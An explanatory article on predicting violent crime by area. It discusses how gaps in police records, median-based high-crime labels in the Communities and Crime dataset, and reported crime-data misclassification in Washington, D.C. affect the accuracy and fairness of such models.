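# Predicting Violent Crime by Area: Median Labels, Police Records and Fairness

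## Predicting crime by area: the basic ideas

Area-level prediction uses a statistical model to forecast or classify crime in a place, which may be a grid cell on a city map, a neighbourhood or a whole town. Police departments use these predictions to decide where to send patrols, and researchers use them to study which local conditions, such as poverty or empty housing, are associated with violence. Most of the models learn from police records, which contain only some of the offences people commit and are less complete in some places than in others.

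Place-based forecasting grew out of hot-spot mapping, in which analysts mark small areas where crime is concentrated, called hot spots, so that police can focus on them. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, dates the idea of predicting hot spots by algorithm to about 2009. That year the National Institute of Justice, a US federal research agency, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026). Commercial products such as PredPol followed.

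Police usually respond to a high-crime prediction by sending extra patrols. A city can also install street lighting or cameras, and a government could use the same prediction to direct youth services or violence-prevention money. The choice of action determines whom a mistake harms. Patrols and street stops burden residents of a wrongly flagged area, while an area that the model wrongly passes over misses out on funding.

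Predicting places differs from predicting people. Person-based systems estimate who is likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one, as the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) explains. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, used criminal records, affiliations and police contacts to list individuals at high risk of shooting someone or being shot (National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2024). An area-level model doesn't list individuals, so a resident who objects has no personal entry to correct. Its output applies to everyone who lives in the area or passes through it, including people about whom the police hold no information.

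### Rates, rankings and labels

A model can predict a rate, such as 360 violent crimes per 100,000 residents. It can also rank places from most to least crime, which is enough for a police chief who has ten patrol cars and wants the ten worst places. Or it can give a yes/no answer on whether a place is high-crime. *A systematic review on spatial crime forecasting* (Kounadi, Ristea and colleagues, 2020) examined 32 studies published between 2000 and 2018 and found that the yes/no form was the most common. Each step from rate to ranking to yes/no answer discards information. For example, a town just over the high-crime threshold and a town far over it get the same yes/no answer.

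Kounadi and colleagues also distinguish forecasting, which concerns a future time, from prediction in a wider sense, which can mean estimating crime in one area with a model built on data from another. The task in the Communities and Crime dataset, a benchmark of US communities, is prediction in this wider sense.

Five invented towns are enough to show how such a model learns. Their crime rates are realistic, since the recorded US violent crime rate was 327.6 per 100,000 people in 2025 (WYDaily, 2026).

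| Town | Residents in poverty | Vacant homes | Recorded violent crimes per 100,000 | Median label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 17% | 7% | 280 | low |
| Birch | 24% | 12% | 500 | high |
| Carrow | 23% | 8% | 270 | low |
| Denby | 9% | 4% | 200 | low |
| Elford | 15% | 11% | 360 | high |

The table is the training data, and each town is one training example. Poverty and vacant homes are the features, the facts the model uses to make its prediction. Real systems use many kinds of features. The police department of Indio, California, used socioeconomic data, probation data and truancy rates to predict burglaries by census block group, according to CNA's *The Use of Predictive Analytics in Policing Bulletin*.

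The last column holds the label, which is the answer the model is trained to predict. A median label marks a town as high-crime if its recorded rate is above the median, and low-crime otherwise. In order, the recorded rates are 200, 270, 280, 360 and 500, so the median, or middle value, is 280. Birch and Elford are above this cut-off and count as high. Ashby is exactly on it, so it counts as low.

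A learning algorithm looks for a rule that turns features into labels with few mistakes. One simple rule fits this table perfectly: predict "high" when more than 10% of homes are vacant. Another candidate, "high" when more than 20% of residents are in poverty, gets only three towns right, because it picks out Carrow and misses Elford. Training would keep the vacancy rule and drop the poverty rule. (No one would train on five towns in practice. A real model needs many more, and its builders test it on towns it has not seen.)

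### What the records leave out

Recorded crime means the offences that police have entered in their records. The true rate is the number of offences actually committed per 100,000 residents. Between the two lies the recorded share, the fraction of an area's offences that ends up in police records under the right category. Leaving aside entries that belong in some other category,

recorded rate = true rate × recorded share.

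Because the towns are invented, their true rates can be invented too.

| Town | Most residents are | True rate | Recorded share | Recorded rate | Label from records | Label from true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Black | 700 | 40% | 280 | low | low |
| Birch | white | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | high | high |
| Carrow | Black | 900 | 30% | 270 | low | high |
| Denby | white | 400 | 50% | 200 | low | low |
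| Elford | Black | 600 | 60% | 360 | high | low |

The median true rate is 700, so Birch and Carrow are the two towns with above-median violence, but the recorded rates put Elford above the median instead of Carrow. This happens because police recorded a larger share of offences in some towns than in others. If they had recorded half of the offences in every town, all five rates would be half their true values, but the ranking and the labels would still be correct. A change in one town's recorded share can also change the label of another town whose own records stay the same. If police had recorded 40% of Elford's offences, its recorded rate would have been 240, the median would have dropped to 270, and Ashby would have been labelled a high-crime town.

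The share of offences that police record depends on several things. One is the reporting rate, the fraction of offences that victims or witnesses report to police. Suppose people in Carrow seldom call, so few of its offences are recorded. Another is discovered crime, meaning offences recorded because an officer was present rather than because someone called. Suppose Elford's police patrol heavily around its empty buildings and record assaults that would go unnoticed elsewhere. How officers classify offences also matters, because an assault filed under a lesser heading drops out of the violent crime count. Enforcement bias is the part of the difference between areas that comes from policing rather than offending, such as Elford's inflated rate. Carrow's low rate in this example comes from residents not calling the police, though bad experiences with the police may be why they don't.

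Reporting differs by place. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of US residents about crimes against them, reported or not. Using this survey, Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, found that police heard of about 38% of violent victimisations of urban residents, 43% for suburban residents and 51% for rural residents. If an urban and a rural town both had a true rate of 700, and police recorded every reported offence and discovered none themselves, the urban town would show a rate of about 266 and the rural town 357, on opposite sides of the cut-off of 280. This is only a rough illustration, because the survey sorts victims by where they live, which may not be where the offence took place. But urban victims reported robbery more often (63%) than suburban victims did (49%), so a single correction for "urban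 under-reporting" would make the robbery figures less accurate.

The police learned of about 48% of violent victimisations nationally in 2024, according to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). The rate was 73% for robbery and 24% for rape or sexual assault. Victims' reasons for not going to the police include fear of reprisal and a belief that the police would not or could not help.

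A model's builders have some choice over which records to use. Ferguson notes that calls for service, arrests and reported crimes can each produce a different map. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the same National Academies workshop that his team kept arrests and other police-generated variables out of its algorithm for predicting victimisation. Excluding them removes one way for enforcement bias to enter the predictions, but crimes that victims never report are still missing from the data.

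The true rate is never fully observed. Victim surveys come closer than police records, but their results depend on how interviewers ask the questions. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its old questionnaire and a redesigned one side by side. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that the old version gave an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimisations that year and the new one 8.2 million. For rape and sexual assault, the estimates were about 561,000 with the old version and 911,000 with the new one, while the two robbery estimates were almost the same. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the gap was generally wider for crimes that often go unreported. The survey also leaves out homicide, because it depends on interviewing victims, and a national sample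 contains too few people from any one town to estimate that town's rate. Area-level models therefore use police records, largely because nothing else is available at that scale.

The central worry about these models is that they can predict police records accurately and still be wrong about violence, which no test that uses only the records will reveal. The vacancy rule matches the recorded label in all five towns, so it would get a perfect score on a standard test. Measured against true rates, it is right in three of the five. It flags Elford, which has less violence than most of the others, and misses Carrow, which has the second most. The poverty rule, which training dropped, is right about violence in every town. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, lists among its limitations the assumption that its database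 holds every crime that happened, "which is untrue". If police patrol the areas the model flags and record more crime there, the new records raise the next forecast. This is called a feedback loop.

### Fairness between places

Fairness criteria usually compare racial groups, so researchers who apply them to towns assign each town to a group based on the makeup of its population. The simplest way is to use the town's largest racial group, as in the second table. This is crude because a town where 51% of residents are Black is grouped with one where 95% are, and a town of 5,000 people counts as much as one of 90,000. Treating towns equally therefore does not guarantee that their residents are treated equally.

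Readers can also easily mistake a claim about an area for a claim about the people who live there. Birch has the highest true rate, 1,000 offences per 100,000 residents in a year. Even if a different resident had committed each offence alone, 99 in 100 residents would have committed none. Some of the offenders may live elsewhere, and many residents of a violent area are at risk of becoming victims. Ratcliffe's research in Philadelphia found that over half of shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home. The racial make-up of a town also gives no information about who committed the offences there.

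With places sorted into groups, two criteria come up again and again. Demographic parity requires that the groups receive the high-crime prediction equally often. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for a prediction of "high" and A for the group,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), takes the actual outcome Y into account:

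P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates: of the towns that really are high-crime, what fraction does the model flag? For y = 0 it compares false positive rates, the fraction of low-crime towns that the model flags by mistake. Equalised odds holds when both rates are the same across groups. The vacancy rule, which flags Birch and Elford, gives these results:

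| | Mostly white towns | Mostly Black towns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted high-crime | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| True positive rate, using recorded labels | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| False positive rate, using recorded labels | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| True positive rate, using true labels | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| False positive rate, using true labels | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

The rule fails demographic parity, and the mostly white towns fare worse by that measure. But a rule that classified every town's violence correctly would also fail, since one of the two white towns but only one of the three Black towns is truly high-crime. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) states more generally that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the outcome is correlated with the group. Defenders of demographic parity can reply that perfection is a poor standard when the outcome data are in doubt.

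Equalised odds avoids that problem, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it, but it depends entirely on Y. The vacancy rule satisfies it perfectly when judged by the recorded labels, but judged by the true labels it misses the one violent Black town and wrongly flags one of the other two Black towns, while making no mistakes about the white towns. The recorded labels for the five towns have differential label error, meaning that they are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. An auditor who had only the records would approve the vacancy rule and reject the poverty rule as unfair to Black towns, even though the poverty rule classifies every town correctly.

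The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that satisfying equalised odds "does no good" if the target is inadequate, and adds that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend this kind of learning altogether. This standard is hard to meet for violent crime because no one knows the true rates. A less drastic option is to find out how far, and in which direction, the records are wrong in a particular place.

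## The Communities and Crime dataset and its median label

Many researchers who study fairness between places use the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 cities and towns in the United States. The dataset has no second measure of violence, so researchers cannot use it to check how far its crime figures are from the true rates. But its documentation is detailed enough to show how a recorded rate becomes a "high-crime" label. Researchers have drawn the line between high and low crime in at least four ways.

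### How the dataset was built

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), Michael Redmond assembled the dataset from the 1990 census, a 1990 federal survey of police departments called LEMAS, and the FBI's crime data for 1995. (The repository, at the University of California, Irvine, collects data for testing learning algorithms.) Redmond kept only communities that appeared in both the census and the crime data, and chose 122 features with any "plausible connection to crime". They include incomes, ages, racial make-up, family structure, rents, boarded-up houses and police budgets.

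The target, or number to predict, is the recorded violent crime rate, which is the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults per 100,000 residents. The income features date from 1989 and most others from 1990, so a model trained on the file links a town's circumstances around 1990 with its police records from about five years later.

Redmond and Baveja (2002) first used the data in a project that did not need labels. Their paper, *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments*, presented the Crime Similarity System, a program that compared cities by their social conditions, crime and policing. It listed the cities most similar to a given one so that their police departments could share experience. The Camden, New Jersey, and Philadelphia police departments helped develop it. In an evaluation with human subjects, Redmond and Baveja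 found that the program gave significantly better support than a conventional database.

Baveja and Redmond's *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?* describes how a department might use such a program. Camden's closest matches included Hartford, Connecticut, which had a higher rate of drug arrests but lower rates of murder and violent crime, so perhaps Camden could learn from Hartford's drug enforcement. Another function helped departments argue for money. For example, Hawthorne, California, could point to Yonkers, New York, a similar place with almost twice as many officers and a 60% lower violent crime rate.

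Both inferences are shaky, since a lower recorded rate can come from less recording as well as from better policing. But mistakes would have done little harm. A poor match might waste a phone call between two police chiefs or pad out a funding request, and a chief who looked at the match would see the actual rates. Researchers added the high-crime label later because they wanted a yes/no problem to test their algorithms on.

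### Gaps and scaling

In some states, a controversy over how to count rapes left the rape figures missing, which made the violent crime totals wrong. Redmond left out the affected communities, many of them in the Midwest, particularly Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. A later release in original units, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), includes communities whose violent crime rate is missing, and has 2,215 entries, 221 more than the first file. Redmond could exclude these places because the figures were visibly missing, but when a police department records serious assaults in a less serious category, its community stays in the data because the total looks complete.

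The police survey left many more values missing. It covered departments with at least 100 officers, plus a random sample of smaller ones, and most communities in the file are small. As a result, 22 of the police variables have no value for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities. Only 319 communities, or 16%, have figures for variables such as officers per resident, requests for police and the racial make-up of the force, and places with large departments are over-represented among them. Another survey variable, the percentage of officers in drug units, has no missing values and a median of 0, probably because someone entered zeros for the departments that the survey did not cover.

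In *us_crime*, a copy of the dataset on the data-sharing site OpenML (Redmond, 2014), 1,871 rows have at least one missing value, so deleting every incomplete row would leave only 123. Researchers therefore tend to delete columns instead. Following earlier work, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) removed every column with missing values in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) kept only six features: the percentage of white residents, the share of households with investment or rental income, and four measures of family structure. Their classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.5% to 85.2%.

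A typical model trained on this dataset learns how census facts relate to recorded crime but has almost no information about policing. The lost variables include officers per resident and requests for police, which might help a researcher detect enforcement bias. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge the problem in passing, noting that more crimes will be reported in neighbourhoods with more policing.

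Redmond also rescaled every numeric column to run from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimal places. The rescaling approximately preserves ratios within a column, so a community with a crime value of 0.30 has about twice the recorded rate of one at 0.15. Values in different columns can't be compared this way, because 0.30 for poverty and 0.30 for unemployment represent different percentages. Any value more than three standard deviations above its column's mean becomes 1.00 (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean), so the communities with the highest recorded rates of violent crime all get the same value, however much those rates differ.

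The scale can be roughly converted back into crimes. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, report a median of 374 in the original units, which corresponds to 0.15 on the scale. Each step of 0.01 therefore stands for about 25 recorded violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and the cap of 1.00 stands for about 2,500 or more.

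### Where the median falls

The file contains no high-crime label. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists its task as regression, which means predicting a number. Researchers who want a yes/no answer create the label themselves by choosing a cut-off. The repository also publishes a frequency table, from which readers can estimate the median. The version below merges some of the upper bands.

| Scaled recorded rate | Communities | Running total |
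|---|---|---|
| 0.000–0.067 | 484 | 484 |
| 0.067–0.133 | 420 | 904 |
| 0.133–0.200 | 284 | 1,188 |
| 0.200–0.267 | 177 | 1,365 |
| 0.267–0.333 | 142 | 1,507 |
| 0.333–0.400 | 113 | 1,620 |
| 0.400–0.533 | 135 | 1,755 |
| 0.533–0.667 | 95 | 1,850 |
| 0.667–0.800 | 57 | 1,907 |
| 0.800–0.933 | 37 | 1,944 |
| 0.933–1.000 | 50 | 1,994 |

With 1,994 communities, the median lies between the 997th and the 998th. The first two bands contain 904 communities and the first three contain 1,188, so the median falls about a third of the way through the third band, at roughly 0.15, which agrees with the repository's figure.

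The distribution has a long upper tail, so the few hundred communities with the highest rates pull the mean up to 0.24, well above the median. Almost half of the communities fall in the bottom two bands, which cover only 13% of the scale, and the rest are spread over the remaining 87%. Only about 700 communities, or 35%, exceed the mean. In the unmerged table, the second-highest band (0.867–0.933) holds 14 communities and the highest holds 50, because every community beyond the cap is placed in the highest band.

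Many communities have violent crime rates close to the median. In the third band, about forty communities share each two-digit value, so the choice between "above the median" and "at or above the median" can matter. The median population in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's unscaled version is 22,792, and a town of that size reaches the cut-off with about 85 recorded violent crimes in a year. Classifying assaults slightly differently could add or remove six crimes, enough to move the town's value by 0.01, past about forty other communities.

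### What the median fixes and what it discards

A median label makes half of the communities high-crime, whatever the level of violence. If every community's recorded rate fell by 50%, the median would also fall by 50% and every label would stay the same. The FBI's national rate did fall by roughly half, from about 685 violent crimes per 100,000 residents in 1995 to 327.6 in 2025. A researcher who rebuilt the dataset from current records and used the same rule would still label half of the communities high-crime.

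A community's label also depends on recorded rates elsewhere. Suppose a town has a recorded rate of 360, just under the cut-off of 374. Its rate could fall by 10%, to 324, and its label would still change to high-crime if rates elsewhere fell by 20%, because the cut-off would drop to about 299.

Adding the 221 communities that Redmond left out could also change the labels of those that remain. If all 221 had rates above the median of 374, the median would move up about 110 places in the ranking, and about 110 communities now labelled high would become low with no change in their own records. If all 221 had rates below the median, about 110 would change from low to high. The true effect is probably smaller, since the missing communities are unlikely all to fall on one side, but no one can calculate it without the missing rape counts.

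The label also omits how far a community's crime rate is from the cut-off, and the differences in this dataset are large. A community at 0.16 has about 400 recorded violent crimes per 100,000 residents, while one at 1.00 has about 2,500 or more. Misclassifying either one counts as one error in training and testing, but a police chief or a violence-prevention fund would care far more about the second.

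An advantage of the median label is that the cap at 1.00 and the few extreme values do not affect it, because it depends only on which side of the median a community falls. A cut-off at the mean would shift whenever values at the top of the range changed, and a model that predicts the scaled rate cannot learn any difference among the communities at the cap.

### Four ways to draw the line

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) used the plain median, as did Balunović and colleagues and Antonucci and colleagues (September 2025). A plain median does not guarantee balanced labels in every subset of the data. When Balunović and colleagues divided the communities into training, validation and test sets, the two labels were nearly even in the training and test sets but split 55.5% to 44.5% among the 319 validation communities.

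Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, computed the median separately for each state. They were testing whether a model that had learned from some states could adapt to a new one after seeing only ten of its communities. The data cover 46 states, with 1 to 278 communities each, and the experiment used the 30 states that had at least 20. A state median suits this design because, with a single national cut-off, a peaceful state might have hardly any high-crime communities for the model to learn from.

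But using each state's median changes which communities count as high-crime. In the previous section's example, the five invented towns had recorded rates of 280 for Ashby, 500 for Birch, 270 for Carrow, 200 for Denby and 360 for Elford. With one median for all five, Birch and Elford counted as high. If Ashby, Carrow and Denby are in one state and Birch and Elford are in another, the medians become 270 and 430, so Ashby becomes high-crime and Elford becomes low-crime. The frequency table pools all the states, so it can't be used to count how many real communities switch in this way.

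Other researchers have labelled only the top 30% of communities as high, reasoning that the label should pick out the highest rates. This puts the cut-off at about 0.28 on the scale, or some 700 recorded violent crimes per 100,000 residents.

Le Quy and colleagues cite that choice as their model, yet they label a community high-crime when its scaled rate is greater than 0.7. That value corresponds to about 1,750 crimes per 100,000, and only 122 communities exceed it, so it is not the 70th percentile. They do not mention the difference, and they seem to have confused a position in the ranking with a position on the scale. They make a similar mistake elsewhere in the survey, where they split the features into two categories at 0.5 and call this "the median value". 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale, whereas the median for the share of residents in poverty, for example, is 0.25.

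| Cut-off | Recorded rate per 100,000 | High-crime communities | Accuracy of always answering "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all communities (0.15) | 374 | about 997 (50%) | 50% |
| Median within each state | differs by state | about half in each state | about 50% |
| 70th percentile (about 0.28) | about 700 | about 598 (30%) | 70% |
| 0.7 on the scale | about 1,750 | 122 (6.1%) | 93.9% |

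Raising the threshold from the overall median to the 70th percentile changes the label of about 399 communities from high to low. Raising it further to the literal value 0.7 changes another 476. In total, about 875 communities, or 44% of the dataset, change labels with no change in the police records.

These differences make it hard to compare published results. An accuracy of 85% is well above chance if the label is the median, but with the 0.7 cut-off it is worse than always predicting "low". Two papers can both "predict high-crime communities" on the same 1,994 places even though one labels eight times as many of them high-crime as the other, and a reader can't tell this from the description alone.

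### Above the median and below the national rate

The median community's recorded rate of 374 was far below the national rate of about 685. The two figures can differ because they weight communities differently. The national rate is all recorded violent crimes divided by the total population, so a large city affects it in proportion to its size. The median counts every community equally, so New York City, with 7.3 million residents, has the same weight as the smallest town in the file, which has 10,005.

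Suppose a country has four towns of 25,000 people, each with a rate of 374, and one city of 100,000 with a rate of 1,000. The towns record 374 crimes between them and the city records 1,000, so the national rate is 687 per 100,000, but the median community's rate is 374. In the real data, larger communities also tend to have higher recorded rates. The correlation between population and the violent crime rate is 0.21 in the original units, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The long upper tail of the distribution also raises the mean of the communities' rates, which is about 600 even without weighting by population. The national rate also covers places that the median does not, including small towns, rural areas and the communities that Redmond left out.

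As a result, many communities labelled high-crime had a lower recorded rate of violent crime than the country as a whole. The national rate of 685 corresponds to roughly 0.27 or 0.28 on the scale, and about 380 of the 997 communities above the median fall below it. The 70th percentile happens to lie close to the national rate, so a label with that cut-off roughly identifies communities above the national rate.

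Some papers make the label sound much stronger than this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues describe communities above the median as places with "violent crime rampant". A community just above the median had about 375 recorded violent crimes per 100,000 residents in a year, or one for every 267 people, which was little more than half the national rate. "Rampant" might suit the 122 communities above 0.7, whose recorded rates were at least two and a half times the national rate.

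Slack and colleagues tested whether someone could hide a classifier's racial bias from two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. For this dataset, they built a classifier that used only race, then hid that fact. Their result would be the same with a more neutral name for the label, but the name they used could lead readers to think that half of American communities are overrun with violence.

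Antonucci and colleagues describe the target as the number of violent crimes in an area and give the median as "374 crimes", but the repository defines the variable as a rate per 100,000 residents. In a town of 22,792 people, 374 crimes would be a rate of about 1,640 per 100,000, more than four times the real cut-off. The error doesn't affect their calculations, because the values are the same under either description. Balunović and colleagues describe the task plainly as predicting whether violent crimes per population are above or below the median.

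Even an accurately worded label can lead readers to judge communities in ways the data do not support. The repository includes an FBI warning that evaluating communities by these figures is too simple, because they leave out many relevant factors. For example, a resort or shopping district may have many crimes that involve visitors, but the rate divides all crimes by the number of residents.

### The case for the median label

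Splitting the data at the median is convenient for testing an algorithm. The two classes are the same size, so guessing gets 50% accuracy and an algorithm that scores higher has learned something. Many fairness methods also need a yes/no target, and researchers like to run the same code on many datasets. Of the fourteen datasets Antonucci and colleagues used, only Communities and Crime lacked a yes/no target, so they split it at the median.

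Balance matters more when a dataset is small. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues set aside 10% of the communities for testing, which is about 199. Around 100 of those are high-crime under the median label, but only about 12 would be under the 0.7 cut-off, and a single error among them would move the true positive rate by about eight percentage points. Fairness measures compare such rates between groups. Each group would have only a few of the 12, so chance could easily produce a large gap or hide one.

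Defenders can add that there is no agreed absolute definition of a high-crime community. Any fixed threshold, such as 400 or 1,000 crimes per 100,000 people, would need a justification and would go out of date as crime rose or fell. The median needs no such justification and moves with the crime rate. Under-recording also doesn't change which communities fall above the median, provided that police everywhere record the same fraction of offences.

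That last condition is the doubtful one. The argument about absolute levels is also weaker than it looks, because a researcher who uses the median avoids choosing a level of violence but still chooses what share of communities to label high-crime. There is no more reason to think that half of all communities are high-crime than that 30% or 6% are. A violence-prevention programme with money for fifty towns, for example, would want the fifty with the most violent crime.

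Accuracy can also be kept readable without an equal split. Balunović and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two classes, because the labels in their datasets are often lopsided. By that measure, a program that always predicts "low" gets 50% at any cut-off. However, a high cut-off would still leave few high-crime examples in a small test set, and avoiding that shortage remains the best technical reason to use the median. That reason concerns the experiment and gives a city no grounds for treating communities above the line differently from those below it.

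The dataset is still in use thirty years after police recorded the crimes in it. Antonucci and colleagues predicted the median label in 2025, but researchers whose methods can handle numbers don't need a cut-off and can predict the crime rate itself. Software packages that supply the data for practice and testing tend to keep the rate. SHAP, a library for explaining model predictions, offers the unscaled version as a regression task, with violent crimes per 100,000 people as the target. The example in RDocumentation's *communities.and.crime*, which documents a fairness package for the statistical language R, also predicts the rate, using 1,969 of the communities. It treats the percentages of Black and of foreign-born residents as sensitive attributes and sets a limit on unfairness without dividing the communities into high-crime and low-crime groups.

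## Washington, D.C.: how violence becomes a police record

In July 2026 the inspector general of Washington, D.C., an independent watchdog over the city's government, published an inspection of how the Metropolitan Police Department collects, classifies and publishes crime data. *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) covers 2015 to 2025 and finds a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's safeguards. The Communities and Crime dataset gives a final crime rate for each town but very little about the police work behind it. In Washington, several sets of investigators have examined that work.

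Mayor Muriel Bowser asked for the inspection in December 2025, after investigations by Republicans in Congress and federal prosecutors had accused the department of making crime look lower than it was. The inspectors read police orders and procedures, interviewed 30 officers and civilian staff, rode along with patrols and examined a sample of incident reports. They wanted to find out whether the department had a system that would catch a wrong classification. They chose not to repeat the earlier investigations and did not check whether the department's past statistics were right.

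The inspection therefore produced no error rate for Washington's crime data. The closest figure comes from a sample of 107 incident reports, begun between 2021 and 2025, that supervisors had rejected and sent back. In 66 of them (62%), the officer had left out required information or had written little or nothing about what happened. In 13 (12%), the supervisor gave no reason for the rejection. Every report in the sample had already failed a supervisor's check, so the 62% cannot be applied to the city's crime reports as a whole. The department did not systematically track how many reports supervisors rejected. The sample also excludes misclassified reports that supervisors approved, which do the most damage to the statistics.

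### The review unit that closed in 2013

Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, staffed by civilian examiners and officers on limited duty. They compared the officer's account of an incident with the offence category and returned reports where the two didn't match. The unit also made the final decision when officers and supervisors disagreed about a category. Its staff worked outside the patrol chain of command, so they did not answer to the commanders whose districts they checked.

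While changing to a new records system, the department closed the unit and never replaced it. District commanders and their supervisors were left to do the checking, though they were short of time and had a stake in the result. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General cites research showing that people have an incentive to influence crime figures when their superiors judge them by those figures.

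No one measured how many more errors went uncorrected after 2013. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) attributes classification errors to the closure, but the inspectors wrote only that errors could now go uncorrected.

The records software also allowed authorised users to change the offence category of an approved report without a second approval, and it did not notify the officer who had written the report. It logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. In August 2025 a police supervisor who believed that three calls concerned a single event told a dispatcher to file them under one number. The dispatcher asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries. Staff told the inspectors that such cases are uncommon, but they had no systematic check to support this.

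The inspector general did not indicate any fraud or intent behind these flaws, as the Associated Press reported, but the inspectors had not set out to investigate particular incidents. Some of the people they interviewed did describe supervisors who influenced classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted. The inspectors included this in their observations on the department's culture and did not say how often it happened.

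### The accusations of manipulation

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, accused Police Chief Pamela Smith of pressing commanders to lower the published crime figures by any means. The staff had interviewed eight district commanders, one of them suspended. Much of the testimony concerned the daily crime report, which covers only nine categories of serious offence. One commander described reporting a shooting that hit nobody to superiors as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which is counted in the daily report. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was "endangerment with a firearm", which is not counted.

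Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, she concluded that officers had misclassified "a significant number" of reports, which made crime look lower, but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges. The phrase "a significant number" is too vague to give an error rate.

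These investigators had political reasons to find manipulation. President Trump had used the allegations to justify taking control of the city's police in August 2025, and officials who opposed him had cited the falling crime figures. Five days after the Republican report, Democratic staff on the same House committee published a reply arguing that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics.

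The most specific evidence comes from the police department's own 554-page internal affairs investigation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that senior officers reclassified hundreds of offences as lesser ones. A captain downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", a category that the daily report leaves out. The captain blamed extreme pressure from superiors at crime briefings. A commander who had reclassified 157 offences said he did so for accuracy. Thirteen officials faced possible dismissal. The investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her staff but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*.

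Downgraded assaults would affect a label that uses the violent crime rate, but the 360 downgraded thefts would not, because theft is not a violent crime. Officers also downgraded different offences in different parts of the city. The 2nd District, which includes the White House and Embassy Row, stood out for its reclassified thefts. In the 7th District, east of the Anacostia River, where most residents are Black, the investigators found that burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon were often misclassified. A lieutenant told them that the district's fall in crime was due to downgrading.

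If the lieutenant was right, police records understated violence in the 7th District, one of the most violent parts of the city. That would be differential label error within a single police department. A model trained on the district's records could rate the area as safer than it was, and a city that relied on the model might give the area less violence-prevention money. A common worry about area-level prediction is the opposite, that heavy policing inflates recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods. The department has not released the investigation, so outsiders cannot work out how large the error was in each district.

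The scrutiny may have changed how officers classify assaults. By mid-May 2026, police figures for the year showed killings down 36% and robberies down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%. Assaults may really have risen, but officers who know that investigators are looking for downgraded reports may also be choosing the more serious category where they once chose a lesser one. A forecasting model trained on these records would treat the increase as a rise in violence either way.

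### From an assault to a statistic

Suppose someone hits a stranger with a bottle outside a bar. The attack enters the violent crime rate only if the victim or a witness tells the police and an officer writes a report that puts the attack in the right category.

The best evidence on the first step is the National Crime Victimization Survey. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the police heard about these shares of offences in 2024:

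| Offence | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Robbery | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% |
| Simple assault | 40% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 24% |

An aggravated assault is, roughly, an attack that involves a weapon or causes serious injury, and a simple assault involves neither. The bottle attack is therefore the kind that police usually learn about. Police also learned of 75% of victimisations that involved a firearm.

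The 2024 shares are still the latest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics released preliminary results for 2025 in October 2026 (Truman and Tapp), but they give only the amount of crime, not the share that victims reported to police. The final results, due in 2027, may show a lower share even if victims behave as before, because the redesigned questionnaire picks up more of the offences that people tend not to report.

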